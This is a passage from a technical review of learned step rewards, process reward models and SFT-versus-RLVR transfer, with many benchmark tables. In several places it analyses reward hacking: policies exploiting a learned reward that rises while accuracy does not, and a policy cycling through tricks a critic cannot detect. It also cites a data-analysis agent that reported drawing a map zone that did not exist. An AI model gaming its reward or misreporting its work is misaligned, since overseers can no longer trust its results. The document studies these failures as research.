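The best version of R-AIRL in seven of the nine settings scored only the last token. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, this version reached 85.8%, while scoring every token led to a collapse to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to the classifier's mistakes on single tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, and this was more common in versions that scored more tokens.

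How R-AIRL uses the scores probably contributes too. It averages a solution's token rewards into one number and gives every token the same advantage, as in ordinary GRPO, so dense scores add noise to training without directing credit to particular steps. Averaging can also hide a late mistake. A ten-step solution that scores +1 on nine steps and −3 on the last averages +0.6, which is only 0.4 below a sound solution that scores +1 throughout, although their last-step scores differ by 4. When only the last token has a score, the classifier is an outcome reward model. The best training results are therefore little evidence about the value of a step reward.

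### Choosing solutions and finding errors

The same classifier can choose among finished solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat choosing one at random in 26 of 27 combinations of dataset, policy and scoring density. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the policy that had collapsed, but this only brought it to 55.7%. For policies trained with a score on the last token, the change ranged from −1.0 to +6.4 points.

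Majority voting is a harder baseline. Fanconi and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-7B after imitation training and compared ways of choosing between them. The figures here are for the last-token scorer on GSM8K and show gains over a random choice, in points.

| Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Highest reward | Vote weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.3 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 5 | +10.9 | +9.9 | +12.3 |
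| 16 | +15.6 | +11.3 | +16.4 |

The learned reward is most useful when there are too few solutions for a meaningful vote. With 16 solutions, weighting the vote by reward adds less than a point.

To test whether the scores locate errors, the researchers took GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, changed one operator or number in the reasoning but not the answer, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. The best scorer, built from Llama and scoring every fifteenth token, placed the drop within seven tokens of the error in 86.1% of cases, though chance alone would give about 56% because the solutions are short. The Llama scorer that rates every token gave a more convincing result on a stricter measure, placing the drop within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

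However, the classifier's corrupted training examples also had changed operators and numbers, so the test shows only that it can find familiar kinds of planted error in grade-school arithmetic. A model's own errors may be harder to find, especially steps like adding shelves to boxes.

### Using the reward on another subject

Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the reward transfers. They trained scorers from Llama and Qwen3-4B on each of three datasets. For each test problem from the three datasets, the scorers chose among 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. All 18 combinations of scorer and test dataset beat a random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. For example, a Llama scorer trained on MMLU-Pro gained 7.7 points on GSM8K, compared with 12.1 for one trained on GSM8K.

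This is encouraging evidence that the scorers learned something beyond one dataset or one model's style. However, majority voting gained 15.6 points on GSM8K with the same policy and number of solutions, more than any of the transferred scorers. Four of the reported gains may also be copying errors, because whenever a scorer trained on MedReason ranked solutions from another dataset, its gain matched that of the scorer trained on the target dataset to a tenth of a point. The test covered only choosing solutions, so it doesn't show whether a policy could train on a reward learned from another subject.

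Wu and colleagues froze a scorer trained partly on Claude's solutions and used it to train a new policy on MATH problems. They penalized badly formatted answers but used no answer labels. The policy did about as well as one trained with an answer checker.

### A critic that compares answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the classifier with a critic that reasons in words. The critic receives a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. It never receives the policy's chain of thought, so the method produces no step scores. The same language model serves as policy and critic, and GRPO trains it in both roles.

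In the mathematics experiments, the critic gets 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's, so it does best to choose an answer only when it is more than 55% sure which one is the expert's. The policy gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. When the two answers are equally good, the critic should declare a tie, which still rewards the policy. Without that option, the critic would have to guess at random.

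Cai and colleagues tested the method, called RARO, on three tasks. The first was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. The second was DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. The third was writing poems, with about 40,000 published poems as the expert examples, and GPT-5 judged the results.

| Task and model | Untrained | Imitation | RARO | Answer checker |
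|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B, accuracy | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7B, accuracy | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B, wins against the expert's poem | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | — |

RARO performed almost as well as training with an answer checker on Countdown, where the critic can verify an answer with a little arithmetic. The gap was wider on DeepMath, where the critic often has to solve the problem itself. On poetry, RARO did much better than imitation, but its rewards oscillated during training, and a language model's judgment is an imperfect measure of a poem's quality.

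With the full method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% on DeepMath. Without reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time, and the model's score was 35.9%. Removing the tie option gave 38.6%, and removing the store of old answers used to keep training the critic gave 35.4%. In that last case, the policy appeared to cycle through tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

### How much still comes from the answer

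These methods all learn from "expert" solutions, but the meaning of "expert" varies. In *AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the expert solutions are mostly the policy's own earlier solutions, kept because a checker found their answers correct.

| Method | Expert material | Role of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | One full solution per problem | Agreement with the expert sorts the policy's solutions |
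| RARO | An answer or a poem, without reasoning | The critic tries to tell the two answers apart |
| rePIRL | Four solutions by Claude per problem | A checker sorts the policy's solutions and adds an outcome reward |
| AIRL-S | Mostly the policy's own right-answer solutions | A checker selects the experts and adds an outcome reward |

R-AIRL needs no separate answer key, but on GSM8K the expert's final answer is the answer key, so comparing the policy's answer with it is the same as checking the answer. Using the result directly as the reward worked better than R-AIRL in all nine settings. If the expert is wrong, R-AIRL puts the policy's correct solutions in the negative set too. Fanconi and colleagues also used answer accuracy to choose which saved version of each model to keep.

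On DeepMath, where the expert contributes only the reference answer, RARO has the same dependence. If the critic always recognized wrong answers and declared a tie between right ones, the policy would get 0.6 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is an outcome reward on a different scale. RARO is independent of answer checking only on tasks like poetry, where good answers need not match.

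rePIRL uses both Claude's solutions and the policy's own correct-answer solutions as expert examples. When Wu and colleagues left out the policy's solutions, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 33.5% to 31.7%, the same as with outcome rewards alone, so Claude's solutions by themselves gave no measurable improvement in that run.

A step reward can also come from expert text without comparing answers. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary imitation is a special case of IRL, so a model that has learned to imitate an expert already contains a reward for each token. They compute it as the log ratio between the token's probabilities under the finished model and under a copy saved halfway through training. When they changed a multiplier in a wage calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, the reward dropped at the wrong digit. This is only one example, and their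 main experiments measured instruction following, so whether such a reward can find invalid steps in longer reasoning remains open.

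## Step scorers on unfamiliar problems

A scorer can face unfamiliar problems, as when one trained on mathematics has to judge an argument about law. It can also face unfamiliar solutions to familiar problems, because a different model wrote them or the policy has changed during training. R-AIRL's scorers remained somewhat useful on new datasets, although majority voting did better. Most other evidence about new subjects also comes from using scorers to choose among finished solutions.

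### Steps and outcomes across 14 subjects

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared an ORM and a PRM that output numbers with an ORM and a PRM that write out a check before giving a verdict. In mathematics, the numerical PRM chose better solutions than the numerical ORM, and the written checks worked better still. But on MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects range from law to engineering, the numerical PRM did no better than the numerical ORM, and the PRM with written checks did worst. The ORM with written checks did best overall, though it took about a hundred times as long per solution as the numerical scorers.

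All the MMLU-Pro scorers had trained on solutions from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, but the pattern held when Lee and colleagues tested them on solutions from five models. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which model generated the solutions. It is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold on new subjects, because the training and test questions came from the same 14 subjects.

The contrast with mathematics may also come from the labels, since people labelled the mathematics steps and a language model labelled the MMLU-Pro steps. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels, the numerical PRM got much worse, so noisy labels could explain why it lost its advantage on MMLU-Pro.

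The PRM with written checks tolerated flipped labels, so its poor result needs another explanation. Its training set included a check only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. Long solutions seldom passed this filter, so the PRM was trained on shorter solutions than it scored in the test. Its gains tended to be smaller in subjects where this mismatch was larger (correlation −0.63). However, relaxing the filter or improving the labels barely reduced the mismatch and didn't improve accuracy, so it remains untested whether the mismatch caused the poor result.

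### Corrected mistakes and long solutions

PRMs are usually trained on the assumption that every step after the first mistake is wrong, which doesn't hold for solutions that correct themselves. Lee and colleagues tested their mathematics scorers on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark. The PRMs were particularly bad at accepting these solutions, and the larger PRMs were worse than the smaller ones.

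But these solutions are flawed positives, and not all of them correct their mistakes. The test would count a solution that adds shelves to boxes and never revisits the step as a recovery, and would penalize a PRM for rejecting it. A scorer that accepted everything would get a perfect score, because every solution in the test has a right answer. The result shows that PRMs can be poor at predicting whether an answer is right, but it is weak evidence about whether they judge steps correctly.

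Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs become less reliable as solutions get longer. Suppose a solution's score is the product of its step scores. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms, so the errors in the step scores add up. For a solution of T steps, they prove that

expected squared error of the log score ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T.

σ² is the minimum average variance of the error per step. Errors can be correlated only if they are at most k steps apart, and ρ limits how much such errors can cancel. The bound grows with length if σ² exceeds 2kρ. If the errors are independent and each step's log score is typically off by 0.1, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 after ten steps and 2.7 after a hundred.

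The corresponding result for ORMs, that their error stays bounded at any length, follows almost directly from assuming that the error's variance doesn't depend on length. The proofs also assume that a right answer implies every step is valid, which rules out self-correction. The experiments used the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores.

Judging a solution by its lowest step score can still penalize length, because wrongly rejecting one step is enough to reject the whole solution. A scorer that wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps would reject 18% of fully valid ten-step solutions and 64% of fifty-step ones, if its mistakes were independent. Both PRMs lost accuracy relative to the ORMs on longer MMLU-Pro solutions. Across subjects, though, the numerical PRM's gain over majority voting had almost no correlation with average length (−0.06).

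### Scoring the link between steps

*ContextPRM* (2025) proposes a scorer that depends less on subject knowledge. For each step, the scorer receives only the question, the previous step and the step itself, and predicts whether the transition is sound. GPT-4o-mini relabelled the training solutions by the same criterion. In 43% of them, the new labels place the first error earlier than the original labels did, and this includes many solutions originally marked as fully correct. The new labels are therefore stricter, but they could also contain more false alarms.

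The test was a majority vote weighted by each solution's score. In nine subjects far from mathematics, ContextPRM improved accuracy by 6.5 points over an ordinary majority vote, compared with 2.2 points for VersaPRM, an earlier scorer trained on the same solutions with the original labels. Used alone, the new labels and the shortened input each improved accuracy by about a point or less over VersaPRM. Together they improved it by 4.3 points, but lowered accuracy in mathematics by 2.2 points.

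Training on a single subject is a better test of transfer. Scorers trained only on psychology or philosophy solutions beat majority voting by 3.6 and 3.4 points in average accuracy across subjects, compared with 1.2 for history and 1.7 for physics. All of them started from a model already trained on mathematics steps, so psychology and philosophy may have helped partly by adding something new.

It is less clear that the scorer learned coherence in particular. The labelling instructions also counted factual errors as bad steps, and some of the published successes are cases where the scorer caught a factual error. In one, a solution wrongly states that the body needs biotin to break down fatty acids. ContextPRM gave this step 0.01, while VersaPRM gave it 0.98. The next step concluded that biotin was essential, and ContextPRM gave it 1.00, since it follows from the step before. Judging the whole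 solution by its lowest step score still catches the mistake. But a scorer with this input can't detect a contradiction with a step further back.

### New wording and new subjects

The log-ratio scorers described earlier compute rewards from a language model's probabilities. The usual alternative adds a small scoring head, which turns the network's internal representation of the text into a number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of scorer from the same models with the same data and loss. They tested them on whole responses, not steps, and measured how often each scorer gave the better of two responses the higher reward, where guessing would give 50%.

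| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

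Log-ratio scorers did worse than the other kind when the wording changed, but better when scorers trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Both kinds scored close to chance in the last row. So the finding that log-ratio scorers generalize worse applies to new wording but not to new subjects.

The reason lies in what a training update changes. Let h be the network's representation of a question and response. If training updates only the scoring head, the reward of a new response changes in proportion to

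h(new) · [h(better) − h(worse)],

where "better" and "worse" are the two responses in the training example. A paraphrase of the better response usually has a similar representation, so its reward rises too. A log-ratio update also depends on whether the exact tokens match. Probabilities at any point in a text must add up to 1, so making "24" more likely after "4 × 6 =" can make "twenty-four" less likely. The same correct step in different words may then get a lower reward.

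Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case of this. If responses are one token long and the representations stay fixed, a log-ratio scorer never does better than chance on tokens that weren't in its training responses. In an experiment with ordinary training, scorers learned to rate a few hand-written responses that agreed with a statement higher than ones that disagreed. On paraphrases of these responses, scoring heads were right every time and log-ratio scorers only 2% of the time.

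Another proposed explanation was that a log-ratio scorer has to learn to write good responses in order to recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a graph problem whose valid answers are routes that visit every point once and return to the start. The log-ratio scorer picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, even though the same model couldn't write a single valid route.

Later work is consistent with a weakness in log-ratio scorers but doesn't establish its cause. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a log-ratio scorer built from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 55.4, while two scoring-head models built from the same model averaged 64.7 and 68.0. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison isn't controlled. IPVRM, the log-ratio scorer that Gao and colleagues trained on every prefix, may well have the same sensitivity to wording.

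### Exact labels from planning problems

In a planning problem such as the Tower of Hanoi, a program can compute the exact effect of each action. Pisano and Navigli (2026) used this in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* to label about a million steps without human annotators, sampled continuations or a language model judge.

| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Allowed, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
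| Allowed, but the best plan then returns to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

Only the label of 0 concerns validity. The other labels measure how well an allowed action serves the goal, assuming perfect play afterwards. They therefore resemble step value, but don't depend on a particular policy's ability.

Pisano and Navigli added these steps to existing mathematics training data. The table shows F1 for finding the first error, before and after the addition. The "other subjects" are biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. They left the unseen planning task out of training.

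| Base model and original training data | ProcessBench | Other subjects | Unseen planning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human labels | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 | 25.7 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, human labels | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 | 63.7 → 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 | 0.0 → 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong existing PRM | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 | 17.3 → 90.3 |

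Mathematical scorers transfer badly to other subjects. On the benchmark that supplied those subjects, the strong PRM initially scored 55.5 in mathematics but averaged only 28.2 elsewhere. Planning data helped in every row, which is good evidence that some of what a scorer learns about rules and preconditions carries over to ordinary text. But the best result outside mathematics was still only 35.7, and part of the gain may come from more training, because the experiments didn't add an equal amount of other data for comparison. The large gains on the unseen planning task are less surprising, because its steps came from the same kind of text templates as the training steps.

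### Data-analysis agents

A data-analysis agent writes code, runs it and reads the output before deciding what to do next. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that existing PRMs misjudge such agents in two ways. They give low scores to harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error message and then looking up the right name. They also miss silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. One agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map, and a PRM accepted the step although the zone wasn't there.

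Some scorers made worse choices as they had more solutions to choose from. The table shows accuracy on DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks.

| Scorer | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| GenPRM, 32B, with written checks | 32.7 | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| DataPRM, 4B | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |

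DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues' own scorer, can run code to check the agent's results, and it gives 0.5 instead of 0 to mistakes that the agent can still correct. A version without either feature reached 38.9 with 16 solutions. Running code over several turns raised this to 39.8, and the intermediate score raised it to 40.9. Most of the advantage over the mathematical PRMs therefore didn't depend on these features, and probably came from training on data-analysis steps. With 16 solutions on a second benchmark of 78 tasks, DataPRM solved only two more tasks than majority voting. TIPS, whose scorers were also trained on agent attempts, had similarly modest results on agent tasks.

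### From choosing solutions to training on the scores

A scorer's mistakes matter more in training than in best-of-N selection. If a policy writes a certain kind of bad solution with probability p, the chance that best-of-N selects one is at most Np, however highly the scorer rates it. For example, if that kind appears once in 100,000 solutions and N is 16, the chance is at most 16 in 100,000. Training has no such fixed limit, because each update can make these solutions more common, which gives the scorer more of them to reward before the next update. The policy then moves towards the solutions that the scorer overrates, even if the problems never change.

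Beam search relies more heavily on the scorer than best-of-N does, because it uses the scores repeatedly while the solution is still unfinished. As Qiu and colleagues increased the search budget on DABStep, accuracy with the 72B mathematical PRM went from 33.6% to 30.9% and then 32.4%, while accuracy with DataPRM rose from 35.3% to 38.9%. Good results in selection are therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a scorer is safe to train on, and a scorer that loses to majority voting on a new subject is a poor candidate for training.

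DataPRM worked as part of a training reward. Qiu and colleagues gave equal weight to the final answer and the average step score, and replaced the last step's score with the outcome whenever the two disagreed. The trained policy reached 78.7% on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.8% on another. It scored higher than a policy trained on outcome rewards alone, and its outputs stayed more varied.

This reward limits how much the policy can gain from the scorer's mistakes. Solutions with right answers earn more than 0.5 and those with wrong answers earn less, so the step scores can only change the order of solutions with the same outcome. This protection is weakest when every answer in a group is wrong, because the step scores alone then determine which solutions become more likely.

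Updating the scorer on the policy's latest solutions is another protection. The best evidence is still PRIME's comparison, in which updated scorers did better than a fixed one, although Gao and colleagues found that updating can fail when the labels are imbalanced. Updating may be especially important for log-ratio scorers like PRIME's because they are sensitive to wording, and a policy's wording can change during training even when its method doesn't.

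PRIME's comparison tests what happens when the model being trained changes, not when the subject does. On legal or medical questions without an answer key, PRIME's method would have no labels to learn from, and DataPRM would need new step labels. Even where answers are available, updating the scorer on them teaches it how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is valid.

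## Whether imitated or rewarded reasoning transfers better

A policy can learn to reason by imitating written solutions (SFT) or by getting rewards for right answers (RLVR). STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) combines the two. A model writes rationales for problems with known answers, keeps those that reach the right answer, and trains on them by imitation. Of the eight attempts at the storeroom problem, STaR would keep six, including the three that add shelves to boxes.

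When a model imitates its own right answers, its first update is almost the same as RLVR's. Bay and Yearick's formula gives GRPO's update on one problem as σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋), where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average parameter changes that would make right and wrong solutions more likely. Imitating only the right solutions gives s̄₊. Averaged over everything the policy might write, these changes cancel out, because making some texts more likely makes others less likely. For a success rate p,

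p s̄₊ + (1 − p) s̄₋ = 0, and therefore s̄₊ = (1 − p)(s̄₊ − s̄₋).

With a large enough group, the two updates therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size. If p = 0.75, the multiplier is 0.25 for imitation and 0.43 for GRPO. The methods diverge after the first update because RLVR samples new solutions after every update, while STaR keeps training on stored ones. Imitating another model differs from the start, since the cancellation holds only for text sampled from the policy.

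### The case against imitation

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) states the usual view in its title. One of the paper's tasks was a card game in which the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. For 5, 4, 10 and 7, one answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, but in the unfamiliar test they count as 11, 12 and 13. A model that has learned to search for an equation should cope with the new values, while one that has only learned to treat every face card as a 10 will fail.

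Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reproduced the main result on this game, a navigation task and a matrix problem. On all three, models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning did much better under the changed conditions than models trained with SFT alone.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved general reasoning less than reinforcement learning did.

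These are very different tests of transfer. In the card game, the new rule contradicts the training rule, so a model that learns the training rule more firmly may do worse for that reason alone. Mathematics problems don't contradict chemistry, so a decline in the card game doesn't imply that imitating mathematical reasoning makes a model worse at science.

### Transfer rises and falls during training

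Jin and colleagues tested models throughout SFT instead of only at the end. In the card game, a Llama model with 11 billion parameters had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the new rule improved until about checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its accuracy under the old rule kept rising. The training loss did not reflect the decline.

They then applied reinforcement learning from many checkpoints. It recovered some of the lost accuracy when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but generally didn't exceed the earlier peak. At those checkpoints, the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems, so it had both successes and failures to learn from.

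A broader experiment followed the same sequence, with SFT on a public set of written mathematical reasoning and then RLVR on other mathematics problems. The "other tests" cover science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

| Model and tests | Best SFT checkpoint for transfer | End of SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 59.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
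| Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other tests | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores what SFT has damaged. The average scores fit that description, but the larger model's results on individual tests do not. About 85% of its decline during SFT came from instruction following, safety and truthfulness. On the three tests of academic subjects, it averaged 42.9 at the best checkpoint, 41.6 at the end of SFT and 45.8 after RLVR. So RLVR raised its scores on unfamiliar academic questions above the earlier peak, while its instruction following hardly recovered. The smaller model regained only about its earlier level on the academic tests.

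The comparison also gives SFT an advantage over RLVR, because the researchers chose the best SFT checkpoint by its transfer scores. A developer who could not test on the unfamiliar tasks would not know when to stop training.

Jin and colleagues also looked for the cause in the model's weights. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a set of directions and how strongly the matrix acts along each. The strengths hardly changed during training, but the directions rotated, and this rotation tracked both the decline and the recovery.

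### When imitation transfers

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to imitate long chains of thought in mathematics can also improve its performance on other tests if training lasts long enough. They had Qwen3-32B solve about 20,000 mathematics problems, kept only the solutions with right answers, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on them. After one pass through the solutions, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, which matches what Huan and colleagues reported for SFT. But over eight passes, its performance on several other tests first fell, then recovered and finally exceeded the base model's.

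Response length moved in the opposite direction to performance. Early in training, the model wrote very long responses that kept exploring unproductive approaches. Later, its responses became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more self-checking. Ren and colleagues think that a model picks up the length of its teacher's reasoning before it learns to reason well. If so, testing the model early in training would make SFT look much worse than it is.

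Repetition mattered more than variety here. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 solutions led to 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% after one pass through all 20,000. Eight passes through the full set, in larger batches, did best (63.3%). But with a high learning rate that never decreased, sixteen passes lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics.

The choice of solutions mattered at least as much. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model before training and after eight passes through four datasets of the same size. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

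| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning, right answers only | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Final write-ups of the same solutions | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning about Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

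The third row serves as a control because its solutions leave out the exploration and keep only the tidy final version. They still raised MMLU-Pro scores by 7 points, so some of what looks like transferred reasoning may be better presentation of answers. Presentation can't account for the whole gain, because the long reasoning added another 5 points on MMLU-Pro and 15 on GPQA-Diamond.

Training on the human solutions made the model worse on every test in the table. These solutions were short and sometimes skipped steps, and earlier studies of SFT often used the same collection. Poor data could therefore explain some of the reported failures of imitation.

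The last row is more surprising because Countdown is only an arithmetic game, yet training on long solutions to it raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 9 points. Ren and colleagues attribute this gain to general procedures such as backtracking and checking. Imitation may also have led the model to use procedures already present in its pretraining data. Only experiments with models trained from scratch can rule this out. A weaker base model, InternLM2.5-20B, hardly improved at mathematics after the same Countdown training.

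Model strength also mattered within the Qwen3 family. After training on the long mathematics solutions, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved less than the one with 14 billion. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion, gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics, and kept writing long responses.

Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five mathematics, science, coding and knowledge tests, which shows that it can transfer well even when the model being trained gets no reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show that imitation is the better method, because SFT used solutions from a stronger model, while under GRPO the model had to find its own. The two runs also used different amounts of compute.

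### Giving imitation as many solutions

RLVR usually sees several solutions to each problem, while SFT often gets one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much of RLVR's advantage comes from this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions to each. The model's average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics benchmarks and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve general benchmarks, which range from planning and science to Chinese exams.

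They then trained the base model by SFT instead, using solutions from the GRPO-trained model, the larger Qwen3-14B, or both. With one correct solution per problem, SFT matched or nearly matched RLVR in mathematics but did worse on the general benchmarks.

Hou and colleagues next matched the SFT data more closely to the data from RLVR. Keeping only problems that the policy had solved during RLVR improved transfer, even though it cut the data to about 10,000 solutions. Including as many correct solutions to each problem as the policy had found during RLVR raised the total to 39,623 and brought SFT close to RLVR. Adding 98,641 solutions with wrong answers brought the total to about 138,000, roughly the number RLVR had used, and closed most of the remaining gap.

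| Source of the solutions | General average, one right solution per problem | General average, about 138,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RLVR-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RLVR, but that is about one standard error of the difference and comes from a single training run of each, so it is better to treat the two as equal. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it again scored about the same as RLVR (42.6 and 42.5).

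This is good evidence that imitation can transfer as well as reward, but the successful imitation depended on RLVR having happened first. In the runs that matched RLVR, at least half of the imitated text came from the RLVR-trained model, and for Qwen2.5-7B at least 90% did. SFT minimizes

−E_q[log π(y | x)],

where q is the distribution of the solutions y in the data. This loss is lowest when π = q, so with enough unfiltered solutions from one model, the trained policy becomes a copy of that model. The data here were not quite unfiltered, since Hou and colleagues set the proportion of right answers to match the RLVR run. Even so, scores of 43.7 for the copy and 43.8 for the original are about what copying should produce. With 138,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT gained less than a third as much as RLVR.

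### Scores below guessing

The general average may also exaggerate how much RLVR improved reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10%, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% after imitating one Qwen3-14B solution per problem. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to name an option.

The models in the study by Hou and colleagues were probably giving answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognize, or running out of space before they answered. A loss of knowledge isn't a plausible explanation, because Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on written mathematics solutions, and their version scored 65.7% on MMLU-Pro at the end of SFT. The base model's score of 9.2% in the study by Hou and colleagues suggests a similar problem, in which case some of the rise to 45.7% under RLVR came from answering in a recognizable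 form.

The table shows how the general averages change without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+. The SFT rows use one correct solution per problem.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | All 12 benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RLVR | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, RLVR-trained model's solutions | 19.4 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RLVR-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
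| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 1.1 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

RLVR's lead over imitating Qwen3-14B shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the mixture shrinks from 3.7 to 0.2. So training on the small datasets may already have transferred nearly as much reasoning as RLVR did, and the larger datasets may have helped partly by correcting how the model gave its answers.

Four of the twelve benchmarks account for 88% of RLVR's gain: the two MMLU-Pro tests, a planning test and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The average gain on the other eight was 1.7 points, and scores on five of them barely changed or fell slightly. The planning gain is harder to dismiss than the MMLU-Pro gain. RLVR raised the planning score from 23.3 to 50.1, while imitating the RLVR-trained model instead raised it to 58.0.

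Giving answers in the format a new test requires is also a kind of transfer, and users care about it. But it is a different ability from solving problems in a new subject, and a short instruction or a few examples might be enough to correct formatting failures. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to report how many responses contained an answer that the grading program could read.

### Text close to the model's own

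One explanation for RLVR's better transfer is that it trains on text the policy was already likely to write. When SFT raises the probability of a token, it pushes up the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while a teacher's token with probability 0.01 gets 0.99. Imitating a different style therefore produces larger changes, which may disturb abilities unrelated to the new task. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that reduce this mismatch by training on the model's own correct solutions and on its rewritten versions of failed ones.

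The results of Hou and colleagues partly support this explanation. Solutions from the RLVR-trained model, a close relative of the base model, transferred better than those from Qwen3-14B. But adding some of the larger model's text helped, so the closest text was not always the best. Ren and colleagues got strong transfer from another model's long solutions after enough training, so closeness is not essential.

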